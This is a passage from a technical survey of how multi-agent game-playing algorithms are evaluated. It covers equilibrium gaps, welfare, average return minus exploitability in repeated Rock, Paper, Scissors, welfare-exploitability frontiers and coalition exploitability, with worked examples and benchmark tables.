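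The results in Sheriff are also the clearest argument for reporting payoff as well as the gap. The meta-solver that always picked the highest-welfare equilibrium converged to an equilibrium of the full game, but not to the one with the highest welfare. Choosing greedily among the policies found so far apparently kept it from finding better ones. The meta-solver that picked the strictest equilibrium also missed the best value in the iterations it had. Projected replicator dynamics reached that value, although it had failed in Trade Comm. The meta-solver that picked equilibria at random quickly found many new policies, but few were useful, so the number of distinct policies (a third measure in the study) was a poor guide to quality.

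Later results cast doubt on the high values. *Neural Population Learning beyond Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Liu, Marris and colleagues, 2024) compared the original JPSRO with a version that stores all its policies in one neural network. Both algorithms converged towards coarse correlated equilibria in all six games tested. But neither reached the highest-welfare equilibrium in Sheriff or Trade Comm, although the 2021 experiments had reached it in both.

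Liu, Marris and colleagues trace the change in the original algorithm's results to how the best-response solver broke ties. When several actions were equally good, the solver in the 2021 experiments always took the first one on its list, whereas theirs spread the choice evenly among them. A fixed tie-breaking rule can coordinate the players' choices, much like a convention agreed in advance, and without it the players settled on worse equilibria. The earlier experiments are therefore weak evidence that JPSRO finds good equilibria unaided, but better evidence for the proposal to report value, because the gap alone would not have revealed the change.

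### Two numbers do not always give a ranking

Value and gap together rank two outcomes only if one is at least as good as the other on both. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the device that picks one cooperator at random beats separate coin tosses, with a higher value (0.5 against 0.45) and a smaller gap (0.2 against 0.3). But (C, C), the random-cooperator device and (D, D) can't be ranked against each other, because each step down in payoff brings a smaller gap. Choosing among them requires a judgement about how much payoff a given amount of stability is worth. Later proposals either build that judgement into a single score or calculate the highest welfare available at each level of deviation gain.

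The value is a list of numbers, one per player, so an evaluator must decide whose payoff counts. The usual choice is to add them up, but the sum depends on the units of each player's payoff. In the Battle of the Sexes, both matching outcomes have a total of 3. Doubling all of player 1's payoffs leaves the strategic situation unchanged, yet the totals become 5 at the opera and 4 at the football. Marris and colleagues acknowledge that maximum-welfare equilibria are sensitive to such rescaling. In Sheriff, the smuggler receives 87% of the highest total, so a researcher who cares about the sheriff would learn little from the sum. Reporting every player's value avoids this problem but produces even fewer clear rankings.

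### Playing without the shared signal

Using the correlated gaps also means assuming that something will coordinate the players when they act. Marris and colleagues distinguish two coordination problems. The players must first agree on an equilibrium, which is as hard for correlated equilibria as for Nash equilibria. They then need a device that draws a strategy profile and sends each player a recommendation, but only for correlated equilibria. Garrido-Merchán notes that, for software agents, this means all the policies must read the same random seed at run time. Agents from different developers may not share a seed.

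Without the correlation device, each player acts independently according to its own marginal of the joint distribution, and the result can be much worse. Suppose two drivers meet at a junction, where getting through is worth 1, waiting is worth 0, and a crash is worth −10 to each driver. A traffic light that sends one driver through at random gives each an expected payoff of 0.5, and the correlated and coarse correlated gaps are both zero. If the light fails and each driver still goes half the time, independently of the other, they crash in a quarter of encounters. Each driver's expected payoff is then (−10 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = −2.25. Each could gain 2.25 by always waiting, so the Nash gap, summed over both drivers, is 4.5.

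Losing the signal does not always do harm. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, the players who always tied would each mix evenly and independently, which is the Nash equilibrium. But the correlated gaps don't show whether losing the signal does harm. For agents that will act without a shared signal, the figures to report are the value and Nash gap of their separate strategies. At the junction, the value is −2.25 each and the Nash gap is 4.5, compared with a value of 0.5 each and a correlated gap of 0 with the signal.

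## A single score: average return minus exploitability

Reporting value and Nash gap separately often leaves two outcomes unranked, because one has a higher payoff and the other is more stable. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) ranks agents in one game by average return minus exploitability. The ranking depends on how heavily exploitability is weighted and on which opponents the agents face in testing. In games where the players' interests are not strictly opposed, an agent can also raise its score by hurting its partner.

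### Forty-three opponents and three measures

A match of repeated Rock, Paper, Scissors lasts 1,000 rounds, and a player's return is its wins minus its losses. A player that chooses uniformly at random breaks even on average. To do better, it has to find patterns in the opponent's past moves, but acting on them can make its own moves predictable.

The test opponents are 43 programs, or bots, from two competitions that Darse Billings ran in the early 2000s. Billings deliberately included some weak ones, such as Rockbot, which always plays Rock, and Copybot, which plays whatever beats its opponent's previous move. Iocainebot, which won the first competition, predicts the opponent's next move in several ways, derives six strategies from each prediction to allow for second-guessing, and follows the strategy that has worked best so far. Greenberg, which won the second competition, adds more advanced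 predictors to this design.

Write P for the pool of bots, u(π, b) for the agent's expected return in a match against bot b, and u′(π, b) for the bot's. The three measures are

PopulationReturn(π) = average over b in P of u(π, b)

WithinPopExpl(π) = max over b in P of u′(π, b)

AggregateScore(π) = PopulationReturn(π) − WithinPopExpl(π)

WithinPopExpl is an estimate of exploitability that takes less computation than the true value, which would require a search over every possible opponent. The estimate is usually too low, since the most successful bot won, on average, only about three quarters as much as opponents trained to exploit the strategy being evaluated.

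Lanctot and colleagues argue that a good agent needs both a high return and robustness. An agent with a high average return can still lose badly to one opponent, and an agent that nobody can beat may be unable to beat anyone. They subtract exploitability from average return because both are in the same units, and they note that other settings might call for different weights.

### What the agents scored

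| Agent | AggregateScore | PopulationReturn | WithinPopExpl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg (bot) | 284.50 | 288.15 | 3.65 |
| Iocainebot (bot) | 250.00 | 255.00 | 5.00 |
| PopRL | 247.02 | 258.00 | 10.98 |
| Biopic (bot) | 159.70 | 196.36 | 36.66 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 155.20 | 201.00 | 45.80 |
| ContRM | 148.51 | 164.77 | 16.27 |
| Phasenbott (bot) | 120.54 | 232.25 | 111.71 |
| Q-learning, recall of 10 rounds | −9.14 (printed as 8.10) | −0.52 | 8.62 |
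| Uniform random play | −9.31 | 0.00 | 9.31 |
| Rockbot (bot) | −1610.12 | −610.12 | 1000.00 |

PopRL, the best learner, trained against both the 43 bots and a copy of itself, and learned to identify which opponent it was facing. ContRM, a regret-minimising method, was the best agent trained in self-play. R-NaD, a method for finding an equilibrium, scored between −50 and −25 because it was fairly hard to exploit but won nothing from weak bots.

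Chinchilla 70B, a language model with no training on the game, predicted the opponent's next move from the list of past moves, and the agent played the move that beats the predicted one. A version with 7 billion parameters had almost the same average return, 198.6 compared with 201.0, but it lost 165.4 points to its worst opponent, while the larger model lost 45.8 to its own. Their aggregate scores were 33.2 and 155.2, so comparing only average returns would have hidden nearly all of the improvement.

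The printed score for Q-learning, 8.10, is wrong. Its average return is −0.52 and its exploitability is 8.62, so the score should be −9.14; the printed figure is their sum. Lanctot and colleagues repeat the error in a 2024 summary and describe Q-learning as the best baseline. The corrected score is close to that of random play, and the best baseline with a short memory is a variant of deep Q-learning, which scores 1.55.

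The score for random play also needs explaining, because random play has a true exploitability of zero. Lanctot and colleagues attribute the 9.31 partly to taking the maximum of noisy estimates. A match between random players has a standard deviation of about 26 points. If each estimate averaged 50 matches, it would typically be off by about 3.7 points, and the highest of 43 such estimates would be about 8. Randbot, which uses the same strategy, has a WithinPopExpl of only 1.20 over 1,000 matches per opponent. Differences of a few points near zero therefore mean little, especially between agents with different numbers of test matches.

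In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) use the benchmark to test programs written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their method resembles double oracle, except that the language model writes each new strategy as code. The best version scored 122.1, slightly below the 126.0 of Gemma 3 27B, a language model that, like Chinchilla, predicted moves one at a time. Neural networks trained in a similar loop scored −532.1, and the paper lists Q-learning at −9.1.

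One of their comparisons shows how much exploitability can affect the score. When Gemini wrote programs without information about the opponents, the average return was 135.3, slightly higher than the 130.2 after it read descriptions of them. But exploitability was 614.2 without the descriptions and 66.7 with them, which gives scores of −478.9 and 63.5. The language models tested are all well behind current ones, so the results are more useful for judging the measure than the abilities of language models.

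### What equal weighting assumes

In a zero-sum game, the most that any bot wins against the agent is the most that the agent loses, so AggregateScore is the agent's average return plus its worst return. Half of that sum is the agent's expected return if a coin toss decides whether it faces a random bot or the bot it does worst against.

Multiplying exploitability by a weight w before subtracting it ranks agents as if they met their worst opponent with probability w/(1 + w) and a randomly chosen bot otherwise. Equal weighting (w = 1) is pessimistic for a tournament with 43 varied entrants, but it may be too optimistic for a program whose opponents can study it and choose how to attack.

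The choice changes the ranking. Phasenbott has a higher return than Biopic but is more exploitable, and it moves ahead when

232.25 − 111.71w > 196.36 − 36.66w

which holds when w is below about 0.48. That corresponds to meeting the worst opponent less than 32% of the time. Phasenbott ranks third among the bots by return and seventh by AggregateScore. It came second in the first competition, according to the ICGA, the International Computer Games Association.

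Two other pairs change places at almost the same weight. PopRL overtakes Iocainebot when the weight is below about 0.50, and Chinchilla 70B overtakes Biopic when it is below about 0.51. Greenberg stays first unless exploitability counts more than 100 times as much as return, because it has the highest return and, among the bots, only Randbot has a lower exploitability.

An evaluator can set a limit on exploitability instead of choosing a weight. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) sets the limit at 0.15 and looks for the largest gain within it. Against 24 opponents, its method gained an average of 0.209 more than equilibrium play and never used a strategy with an exploitability above 0.150. A fixed mixture gained slightly more, 0.227, but its exploitability reached 2.04.

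The same work shows that a small allowance can be worthwhile. Against an opponent who called far too often, an agent with an accurate model of that opponent could get 46% of the maximum gain with 6% of the exploitability of a full best response. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) limits the agent's possible losses instead. Its algorithm won more from weak poker players than an equilibrium strategy did, while risking almost nothing. Against an opponent who played at random half the time, however, an ordinary learning algorithm without that protection eventually won more. An evaluator who still needs a weight can take it from the slope of a frontier between welfare and deviation gain.

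AggregateScore would rank equilibrium strategies by average return alone, whatever the weight, so their order would depend entirely on which weak opponents are in the pool. In Kuhn poker, for example, *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy* (2026) finds that the choice of equilibrium affects the result against a player who folds too often.

### Which opponents are in the pool

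A few very weak bots account for much of the average return. Chinchilla 70B won between 846 and 1,000 points from each of the six lowest-ranked bots, and those points made up two thirds of its total. Without those six bots, the same play would have an average return of 78.7 instead of 201.0 and a score of 32.9 instead of 155.2. The exploitability term can depend on a single bot. Chinchilla's worst result was against Phasenbott, and removing only that bot would raise its score to about 167.

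Hennes and colleagues also used the score for matches of 100 hands of Leduc poker, with a pool of just three opponents: an equilibrium strategy computed by CFR+, a player who always calls, and a player who folds whenever possible. Their best programs, refined with an evolutionary search system called AlphaEvolve, scored 44.9, while the CFR+ strategy itself scored 39.8. The individual results show how much this depends on one opponent:

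| Average return against | AlphaEvolve programs | CFR+ strategy |
|---|---|---|
| CFR+ strategy | −4.4 | 0.0 |
| Player who always calls | 110.3 | 62.1 |
| Player who folds whenever possible | 42.0 | 57.4 |
| **AggregateScore, all three opponents** | 44.9 | 39.8 |
| **AggregateScore without the caller** | 14.4 | 28.7 |

Removing the caller from the pool reverses the ranking. The pool also contains no player that tries to exploit the agent. The CFR+ player follows a fixed strategy that doesn't adapt to mistakes, so the 4.4 points that the AlphaEvolve programs lost to it could be far below their exploitability.

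In *Population-dependent agent performance in non-transitive games*, Deng, Xu and colleagues studied how the pool of agents affects average returns. They ran 54 agents of 18 types in 500-round matches of Rock, Paper, Scissors and compared the results with those from a pool of 19 agents. The two rankings of the 18 types had a correlation of 0.65, where 1 would mean identical order. A recurrent neural network, which carries a memory of earlier rounds, came first in the larger pool, and a reinforcement learner came first in the smaller one.

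They then repeated the comparison with nine agents, leaving out the most exploitable types. The recurrent network came first again, so its success did not come only from easy wins. But an older version of the reinforcement learner fell from tenth out of 54 to last.

Another problem is that PopRL earned its 247.02 against the same bots it had trained against. The score is therefore good evidence that it learned to beat this pool, but weaker evidence that it could beat new opponents. When Lanctot and colleagues trained an agent with the same underlying algorithm against all the bots, it earned about 220 per match. When they held ten bots back from training, agents earned only 120 to 130 against those ten.

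Some scoring rules reduce the influence of very weak bots. Many contests count only who wins each match, as the essay *Rock Paper Scissors is not solved, in practice* points out, so beating Rockbot by 1,000 rounds is worth no more than beating a strong bot by 10. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning in the Generalized Rock-Paper-Scissors Game* (Mali and Czibula, 2023) reports the agent's reward as a share of the maximum available against each fixed opponent. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) reports a poker agent's pool average, its result against an equilibrium strategy and its result against each opponent separately, because an average can hide the effect of a single opponent. Separate results don't produce a single ranking, but readers can see where an agent's advantage comes from.

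### Why the formula fails in general-sum games

Lanctot and colleagues suggest that testing against a population may be the only satisfying way to evaluate agents in general-sum or many-player games, but also say other domains may need new metrics. Their formula relies on the opponent's return being the agent's loss.

In a general-sum game, both players can gain at once. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) tested language models on a version of Rock, Paper, Scissors where a win scores 3 points, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Two players who take turns winning average 1 point each per round, while two who always tie get 0. If the pool contained only that opponent, AggregateScore would be 0 in both cases (1 − 1 and 0 − 0), even though both players prefer the first.

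The Stag Hunt gives a worse result. Suppose half the pool hunts stag and half hunts hare. An agent that always hunts stag gets 4 from the first half and 0 from the second, an average of 2. Its most successful partner gets 4, so its score is 2 − 4 = −2. An agent that always hunts hare gets 3 from everyone, and its most successful partner also gets 3, so it scores 3 − 3 = 0.

Preferring Hare in this pool is reasonable because its average return is higher. But the formula also counts the 4 that a stag-hunting partner receives as damage to the agent, even though both hunters have just had their best possible outcome. In a pool made up entirely of stag hunters, Stag would score 4 − 4 = 0 and Hare would score 3 − 0 = 3. Hare would score higher despite its lower return because it leaves the partner with nothing.

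One repair is to subtract the agent's own loss. Hennes and colleagues define exploitability as the negative of the agent's lowest return against any member of the pool. This leaves every score in a zero-sum game unchanged and ignores what partners earn. Adding the average and lowest returns gives Stag 2 + 0 = 2 in the even pool and Hare 3 + 3 = 6. In the pool of stag hunters, Stag correctly ranks above Hare, 8 to 6. However, a single hare hunter in a pool of a thousand puts Hare ahead again, because Stag's lowest return drops from 4 to 0.

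Another fix is to subtract a deviation gain. Li and colleagues measure exploitability as the average of the players' deviation gains, which has the advantage of being defined for general-sum games. But a deviation gain is defined for a strategy profile, so the evaluator has to choose the agent's opponents. Measuring the gain against the whole pool always gives the same ranking as average return alone. If R is the agent's average return and B is the highest average return that any strategy could get from the pool, the gain is B − R and the score is R − (B − R) = 2R − B, where B is the same for every agent.

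Measuring the gain when the agent plays a copy of itself is more informative. In a symmetric two-player zero-sum game, this gain equals the agent's exploitability. In the Stag Hunt, it is zero for both Stag and Hare, because both matching outcomes are equilibria. The table compares the rules in the even pool and in a pool with nine stag hunters for every hare hunter:

| Subtracted from average return | Even pool: Stag | Even pool: Hare | Nine to one: Stag | Nine to one: Hare |
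|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest partner return (original) | −2 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Minus the agent's lowest return | 2 | 6 | 3.6 | 6 |
| Deviation gain against the pool | 1 | 3 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Deviation gain against a copy | 2 | 3 | 3.6 | 3 |

When nine in ten partners hunt stag, the two repairs favour different strategies. Subtracting the agent's own loss favours Hare, because a stag hunter can still end up with nothing, while subtracting a deviation gain favours Stag, because its average payoff is higher and two stag hunters have no reason to switch. The first repair suits an agent that must avoid bad outcomes with any partner. The second tests whether the agent's behaviour would be stable among copies of itself, but does not protect against a partner who behaves differently.

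The ranking also depends on the units in which payoffs are recorded. In the nine-to-one pool, the original formula gives Hare a score of 0 and Stag a score of −0.4. If the partner's payoffs were recorded in units twice as large, their numerical values would halve, and the scores would become 3.6 − 2 = 1.6 for Stag and 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 for Hare. Stag would then rank higher, although nobody's incentives would have changed.

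Both repairs avoid this problem as long as they use only the agent's own payoffs and the agent always plays the same role. The problem returns if the agent plays both roles and the evaluator adds the results, or if the score averages the gains of all players, as Li and colleagues' score does. Doubling the payoffs in one role then doubles that role's influence on the combined score.

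## The trade-off between welfare and deviation gain, for single players and groups

Any score that subtracts a weighted deviation gain from payoff requires choosing a weight, which the rules of the game do not determine. Liu and colleagues defer that choice by calculating the highest social welfare the players can reach for every limit on how much a single player may gain by deviating. The resulting curve, the exploitability welfare frontier, shows how much more welfare each increase in the limit makes possible. They also measure how much groups can gain by deviating together.

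### The frontier and its shape

Let W(σ) be the social welfare of a joint distribution σ. Let E(σ) be the most that any one player could gain by committing to a fixed action while the others follow their recommendations. (The CCE gap adds up the same gains over all players.) The frontier at a limit e is

F(e) = max of W(σ) over all joint distributions σ with E(σ) ≤ e

F(0) is the welfare of the best coarse correlated equilibrium. When e is large enough to allow every distribution, F(e) is the highest welfare in the game. Between these extremes, the frontier has the same general shape in every finite game.

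It never falls, because raising the limit leaves every previously allowed distribution available.

F is also concave, which means that each increase in the limit adds at most as much welfare as an earlier increase of the same size. Suppose σ is the best distribution at a limit of 0.1 and τ is the best at 0.3. If a mediator draws from each half the time, welfare is the average of F(0.1) and F(0.3). A player who commits to a fixed action gains the average of that action's gains against σ and τ, which is at most 0.2. So F(0.2) is at least halfway between F(0.1) and F(0.3), and the same argument works for other limits and proportions.

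The frontier consists of straight segments. Welfare and deviation gains are both linear in the probabilities, so a linear program can find F(e). Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value, and here the dual's constraints do not depend on e. The dual's solution always lies at one of finitely many corner points, each of which corresponds to a straight line in e, and F(e) is the value of the lowest line at e.

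### The frontier of the Prisoner's Dilemma

Let p be the probability of (C, C) and q the combined probability of (C, D) and (D, C), with (D, D) taking the rest. Social welfare is 1.2 at (C, C), 1.0 when one player cooperates and 0.4 at (D, D), so

W = 0.4 + 0.8p + 0.6q

The best commitment is always D. It gains a player 0.4 whenever the recommendation was (C, C) and 0.2 whenever that player would have been the only cooperator. Dividing q equally between the two players keeps the larger of their gains as low as possible:

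E = 0.4p + 0.2(q/2) = 0.4p + 0.1q

Moving probability from (D, D) to the outcomes with one cooperator adds 0.6 / 0.1 = 6 units of welfare per unit of deviation gain. Moving it to (C, C) adds only 0.8 / 0.4 = 2. The best distribution therefore raises q first, until q = 1 at a limit of 0.1. After that, welfare can rise only by replacing outcomes with one cooperator by (C, C). A full replacement adds 0.2 to welfare and 0.3 to the largest gain, a rate of 2/3. So

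F(e) = 0.4 + 6e, for e from 0 to 0.1

F(e) = 1.0 + (2/3)(e − 0.1), for e from 0.1 to 0.4

F(e) = 1.2, for higher limits

The corners are (D, D), the half-and-half mix of (C, D) and (D, C), and (C, C). Moving from (D, D) to the mix achieves three quarters of the possible improvement in welfare, and the deviation gain at the mix is a quarter of that at (C, C).

The same calculation gives very different curves for other games:

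| Game | F(0) | Highest welfare | Limit needed to reach it | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 6, then 2/3 |
| Chicken | 5.33 | 6 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Battle of the Sexes | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

In the Stag Hunt and the Battle of the Sexes, an equilibrium achieves the highest possible welfare, so there is no trade-off and the frontier is flat. Players may still fail to reach the best equilibrium or to agree on which one to play.

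At the other extreme, Liu and colleagues prove that the slope has no upper bound. Suppose the lone cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma gets 0.19 instead of 0. (D, D) is still the only equilibrium, with a welfare of 0.4. But the half-and-half mix now has a welfare of 1.19, and neither player can gain more than 0.005 by deviating. The initial slope is 0.79 / 0.005 = 158. An evaluator who accepted only exact equilibria would reject this mix because of that 0.005 gain, even though its welfare is almost three times that of (D, D).

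The half-and-half mix needs a shared signal. Without one, players in the original game at a limit of 0.1 do best by cooperating independently about 37% of the time, for a welfare of 0.79 instead of 1.0. The curve for independent strategies also need not be concave, because averaging two independent profiles usually produces a correlated one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the slope of that curve jumps from about 1.6 to 3 at a limit of 0.192, where the best profile changes from both players sometimes cooperating to only one player cooperating.

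### Weights as slopes

Now suppose an evaluator scores each distribution by W − wE, as the bot score does with average return and exploitability. On a graph of the frontier, this amounts to sliding a line of slope w down from above until it touches the curve. The line touches at the corner where the slope changes from more than w to less than w:

| Weight on the largest gain | Distribution with the highest score |
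|---|---|
| Above 6 | (D, D) |
| Between 2/3 and 6 | Half (C, D), half (D, C) |
| Below 2/3 | (C, C) |

A weight is the amount of welfare an evaluator would give up to reduce the largest deviation gain by one unit. With a weight of 1, the scores are 0.4 for (D, D), 0.9 for the mix and 0.8 for (C, C). The mix has the highest score over a ninefold range of weights, so the exact choice matters little here unless the evaluator cares a great deal or very little about stability.

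The critical weights depend on how the evaluator combines the players' payoffs. If the score used the average payoff instead of the total, they would be 3 and 1/3. A weight of 1 would still select the mix, but (C, C) and (D, D) would then tie at 0.2.

A weight can single out only a corner of the frontier. At a weight of exactly 6, every distribution on the first segment ties, and at any other weight the best distribution is at one of that segment's ends or further along the frontier. An evaluator who wants the best outcome with a deviation gain of at most 0.05 can't express that as a weight, but can read the answer off the frontier. The highest welfare within that limit is 0.7, which the players reach by following the mix half the time and playing (D, D) otherwise.

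### Counting welfare only below a tolerance

Other researchers fix one tolerance and count welfare only for solutions that stay within it, which is equivalent to choosing a single point on the frontier. Pathak, Oad and colleagues (2026), in *Game, Set, Quantum*, apply this rule to a Bayesian congestion game. Each player chooses one of two resources and earns less the more players choose the same one. On average, half of the players privately get a bonus of 0.5 for using the second resource. A mediator who knows which players get the bonus recommends a resource to each player.

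The mediator was a small quantum circuit, simulated on ordinary computers. Pathak and colleagues trained it to maximise welfare minus a penalty on the players' positive deviation gains, and raised the weight of the penalty from 1 to 50 during training. From each run, they kept the version with the highest welfare among those whose largest deviation gain was at most 0.001. If no version passed, the run counted as a failure. A linear program gave the best possible welfare for comparison:

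| Players | Runs that passed | Average welfare of those runs | Best possible welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 of 5 | 0.374 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 5 of 5 | 0.700 | 0.813 |
| 6 | 5 of 5 | 0.847 | 1.252 |
| 8 | 4 of 5 | 1.159 | 1.727 |

The pass rate barely changes as the number of players grows, but the circuit's welfare falls from almost the best possible to two thirds of it. Detecting this decline requires comparing the circuit's welfare with the frontier, which gives the best welfare available at about the same level of stability.

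A tolerance can also be too strict for the precision of the measurement. When Pathak and colleagues added simulated hardware noise to the four-player circuit, welfare dropped from 0.700 to 0.538 under one noise model and 0.448 under another. The largest deviation gains in the noisy tests ranged from 0.005 to 0.031, above the tolerance of 0.001, so no run passed. But the noisy tests estimated each probability from 4,096 samples, with a standard error of up to 0.0078, which is larger than the tolerance. These failures are therefore weak evidence about how stable the noisy circuit's recommendations were.

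The tolerance is lenient in another respect, because Pathak and colleagues multiply each gain by the probability that the player has a given type and receives a given recommendation. A recommendation that comes up 1% of the time could therefore pass even if a player would gain 0.1 by disobeying it.

The slope of the frontier helps explain why they could train with a weighted penalty and then apply a strict tolerance. If the weight exceeds the steepest slope, the distribution with the highest score has no positive deviation gains. Their cap of 50 on the weight was apparently high enough for this game, but would not be for every game. In the variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma where a lone cooperator gets 0.19, the half-and-half mix has a welfare of 1.19 and deviation gains that add up to 0.01. With a weight of 50, the mix would still score 0.69, compared with 0.4 for (D, D), but each player's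 gain of 0.005 would exceed the tolerance.

### Why groups often have no stable outcome

The frontier limits only what a player can gain by deviating alone, so it does not account for the 0.4 that each player at (D, D) would gain if both switched together. In 1959, Robert Aumann proposed a stricter condition, the strong Nash equilibrium, in which no group of players can all gain by deviating together.

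The Prisoner's Dilemma has no such equilibrium. If either player ever cooperates, that player can gain alone by defecting, and if neither does, both can gain by cooperating together. This argument applies to every joint distribution over actions, including correlated ones.

In 1987, Douglas Bernheim, Bezalel Peleg and Michael Whinston argued that this counts too many deviations. A joint switch to (C, C) is not credible, because each player would then want to defect. They defined coalition-proof equilibrium to count only deviations that no smaller group within the coalition would then want to abandon, which makes (D, D) stable.

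With three players, even this weaker condition can be impossible to meet. Liu and colleagues adapt an example in which three players divide five coins. Each player ranks all three. If at least two give the same ranking, the player ranked first gets three coins, the second gets two and the third gets none. Otherwise, nobody gets anything.

In any coarse correlated equilibrium, we can number the players 1, 2 and 3 from highest to lowest expected payoff. Since there are only five coins to share, player 2 expects at most 2.5 coins and player 3 at most 5/3. Both gain if they agree to name the ranking 2, 3, 1, which gives player 2 three coins and player 3 two. Player 2 cannot get more than three coins. Player 3 could do better only if matching player 1's ranking earned it more than two coins on average, but then it would already have had a reason to deviate alone from the original equilibrium.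 Neither player therefore has a reason to break the agreement, so no coarse correlated equilibrium of this game is coalition-proof.

### Coalition exploitability

Since a perfectly stable outcome may not exist, Liu and colleagues look for the most stable one available. They define the coalition exploitability of a joint distribution σ as

CoalExpl(σ) = max over groups S and joint actions a′ of S of [ (1/|S|) × Σ over i in S of (expected gain of player i when S switches to a′) ]

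Here |S| is the number of players in the group, and groups of one are included. A distribution that minimizes the function is a minimum average-strong equilibrium. At least one exists in every finite game, because the function is continuous and the set of joint distributions is closed and bounded.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, there are three groups to check: each player alone and the pair.

| Joint distribution | Best gain for one player | Best average gain for the pair | Coalition exploitability |
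|---|---|---|---|
| (C, C) | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| (D, D) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Half (C, D), half (D, C) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The minimum average-strong equilibrium is the half-and-half mix. It is not a Nash equilibrium, since each player could still gain 0.1 by always defecting. Reducing that gain further would move the players down the steep part of the frontier and raise the amount the pair could gain by deviating together.

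(C, C) and (D, D) have the same coalition exploitability, but the largest gain comes from a single player deviating at (C, C) and from the pair deviating together at (D, D). An evaluator who expects agents to act alone should prefer (D, D), while one who expects them to negotiate may prefer (C, C). Evaluators should therefore also report which player or group gains the most.

In the coin game, some pair of players can always gain at least 5/6 of a coin each by deviating together. Any pair can secure all five coins, so the three pairs could secure 15 coins in total if each deviated separately. The players' total payoff is at most five coins and each player belongs to two pairs, so the pairs' current payoffs sum to at most 10. Their combined gains are therefore at least five coins, and at least one pair can gain 5/3 coins or more. The players can reach this minimum by drawing a ranking at random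 and all naming it.

Coalition exploitability is also a measure of welfare. If all n players deviate together, the most they can gain on average is

(highest welfare in the game − W) / n

In an n-player game, a coalition exploitability of k guarantees that welfare is within nk of the maximum. In the Stag Hunt with payoffs of 4 and 3, coalition exploitability is 1 at (Hare, Hare) and 0 at (Stag, Stag), whereas the Nash gap is 0 at both. Like the Nash gap, however, coalition exploitability does not measure the stability margin.

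### Finding the frontier by binary search

In a small game, one can add the limit on deviation gains to a linear program and solve it directly. The program has a variable for every profile, so a game with 30 players and two actions each would need about a billion variables. Liu and colleagues therefore compute coalition exploitability with an iterative method, which they reuse to compute the frontier.

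The method treats the problem as a two-player zero-sum game. A correlator chooses a profile for everyone to follow, and a deviator chooses a group and a joint action for it. The deviator's payoff is the group's average gain. In each round, each side chooses the option that would have done best against the opponent's past choices, after adding random noise. The correlator's average choice approaches a minimum average-strong equilibrium, with an error that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of rounds. Since each side chooses only one option per round, the program doesn't need to store a full distribution over profiles.

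To find the frontier, they keep only single players and the group of all players, and give them different weights. Let H be the average gain available to the whole group, which is the shortfall from the highest welfare divided by n. For a weight w between 0 and 1, the method minimises the larger of

w × E and (1 − w) × H

A higher w makes single-player gains more important, so the solution has a smaller E and a lower welfare. A binary search then finds the w whose solution just meets the target:

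1. Start with 0 and 1 as the lower and upper bounds on w.
2. Solve the problem for the w halfway between them.
3. If E is within the limit, record the welfare and make this w the new upper bound. Otherwise, make it the new lower bound.
4. Repeat until the bounds are close enough together.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a limit of 0.05, the search runs as follows:

| Step | w | Largest single gain | Welfare | Within the limit? |
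|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.0 | No |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.067 | 0.8 | No |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.04 | 0.64 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.8125 | 0.055 | 0.727 | No |
| 5 | 0.84375 | 0.048 | 0.686 | Yes |

The search converges to w = 5/6 and a welfare of 0.7, as the formula for F predicts. The first step, with equal weights, gives the half-and-half mix, because with two players the unweighted problem is to find a minimum average-strong equilibrium.

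### What the experiments found

Liu and colleagues compared their method with four standard no-regret learning algorithms, in which each player learns independently. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard algorithms converged to (D, D), with a welfare of 0.4, while their method found the mix, with a welfare of 1.0. In a Stag Hunt, all four standard algorithms reached the worse equilibrium, while their method reached the better one.

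The Stag Hunt result depends partly on where learning began. Two stag hunters got 1 each, two hare hunters got 0.5 each, and when the players chose differently, the stag hunter got 0.1 and the hare hunter got 0.8. Hunting stag is the better choice only if the partner hunts stag more than two thirds of the time. Three of the standard algorithms started with both actions equally likely, so each player's best response was hunting hare from the first round.

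The new method is also centralized. It uses every player's payoffs to choose a joint distribution for them, whereas the standard algorithms let each player pursue its own payoff. The new method's results show that better outcomes exist, but not that independent agents would find them.

In the third game, three players each chose between a fast road and a slow road. The slow road gave a player 0.25, and the fast road gave 1.5 minus half the number of players on it. In the symmetric equilibrium, each player takes the fast road three quarters of the time and averages 0.25 on either road, so welfare is 0.75. If the players took turns so that exactly one used the fast road at a time, welfare would be 1.5. In this game and in Chicken, the new method had lower coalition exploitability and higher welfare than the standard algorithms.

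The most informative comparison used games with random payoffs. Liu and colleagues calculated the lowest coalition exploitability that a coarse correlated equilibrium could have, and it was close to the minimum over all joint distributions. The standard algorithms had much higher coalition exploitability. In these games, players could therefore become far more resistant to group deviations without giving anyone a reason to deviate alone. Most of the standard algorithms' weakness to group deviations came from which equilibrium they reached.

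In larger games made up of two-player contests, Liu and colleagues considered only coalitions of one or two players. The coalition exploitability of the standard algorithms' average play rose as the games grew. Results from games with random payoffs are a limited guide to real negotiations, where players' interests usually have more structure.

### Can the members of a group share their gains?

Averaging a group's gains assumes that members who win can compensate members who lose. A game from Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, shows how much depends on this:

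| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| **B** | −2, −2 | 10, −3 |

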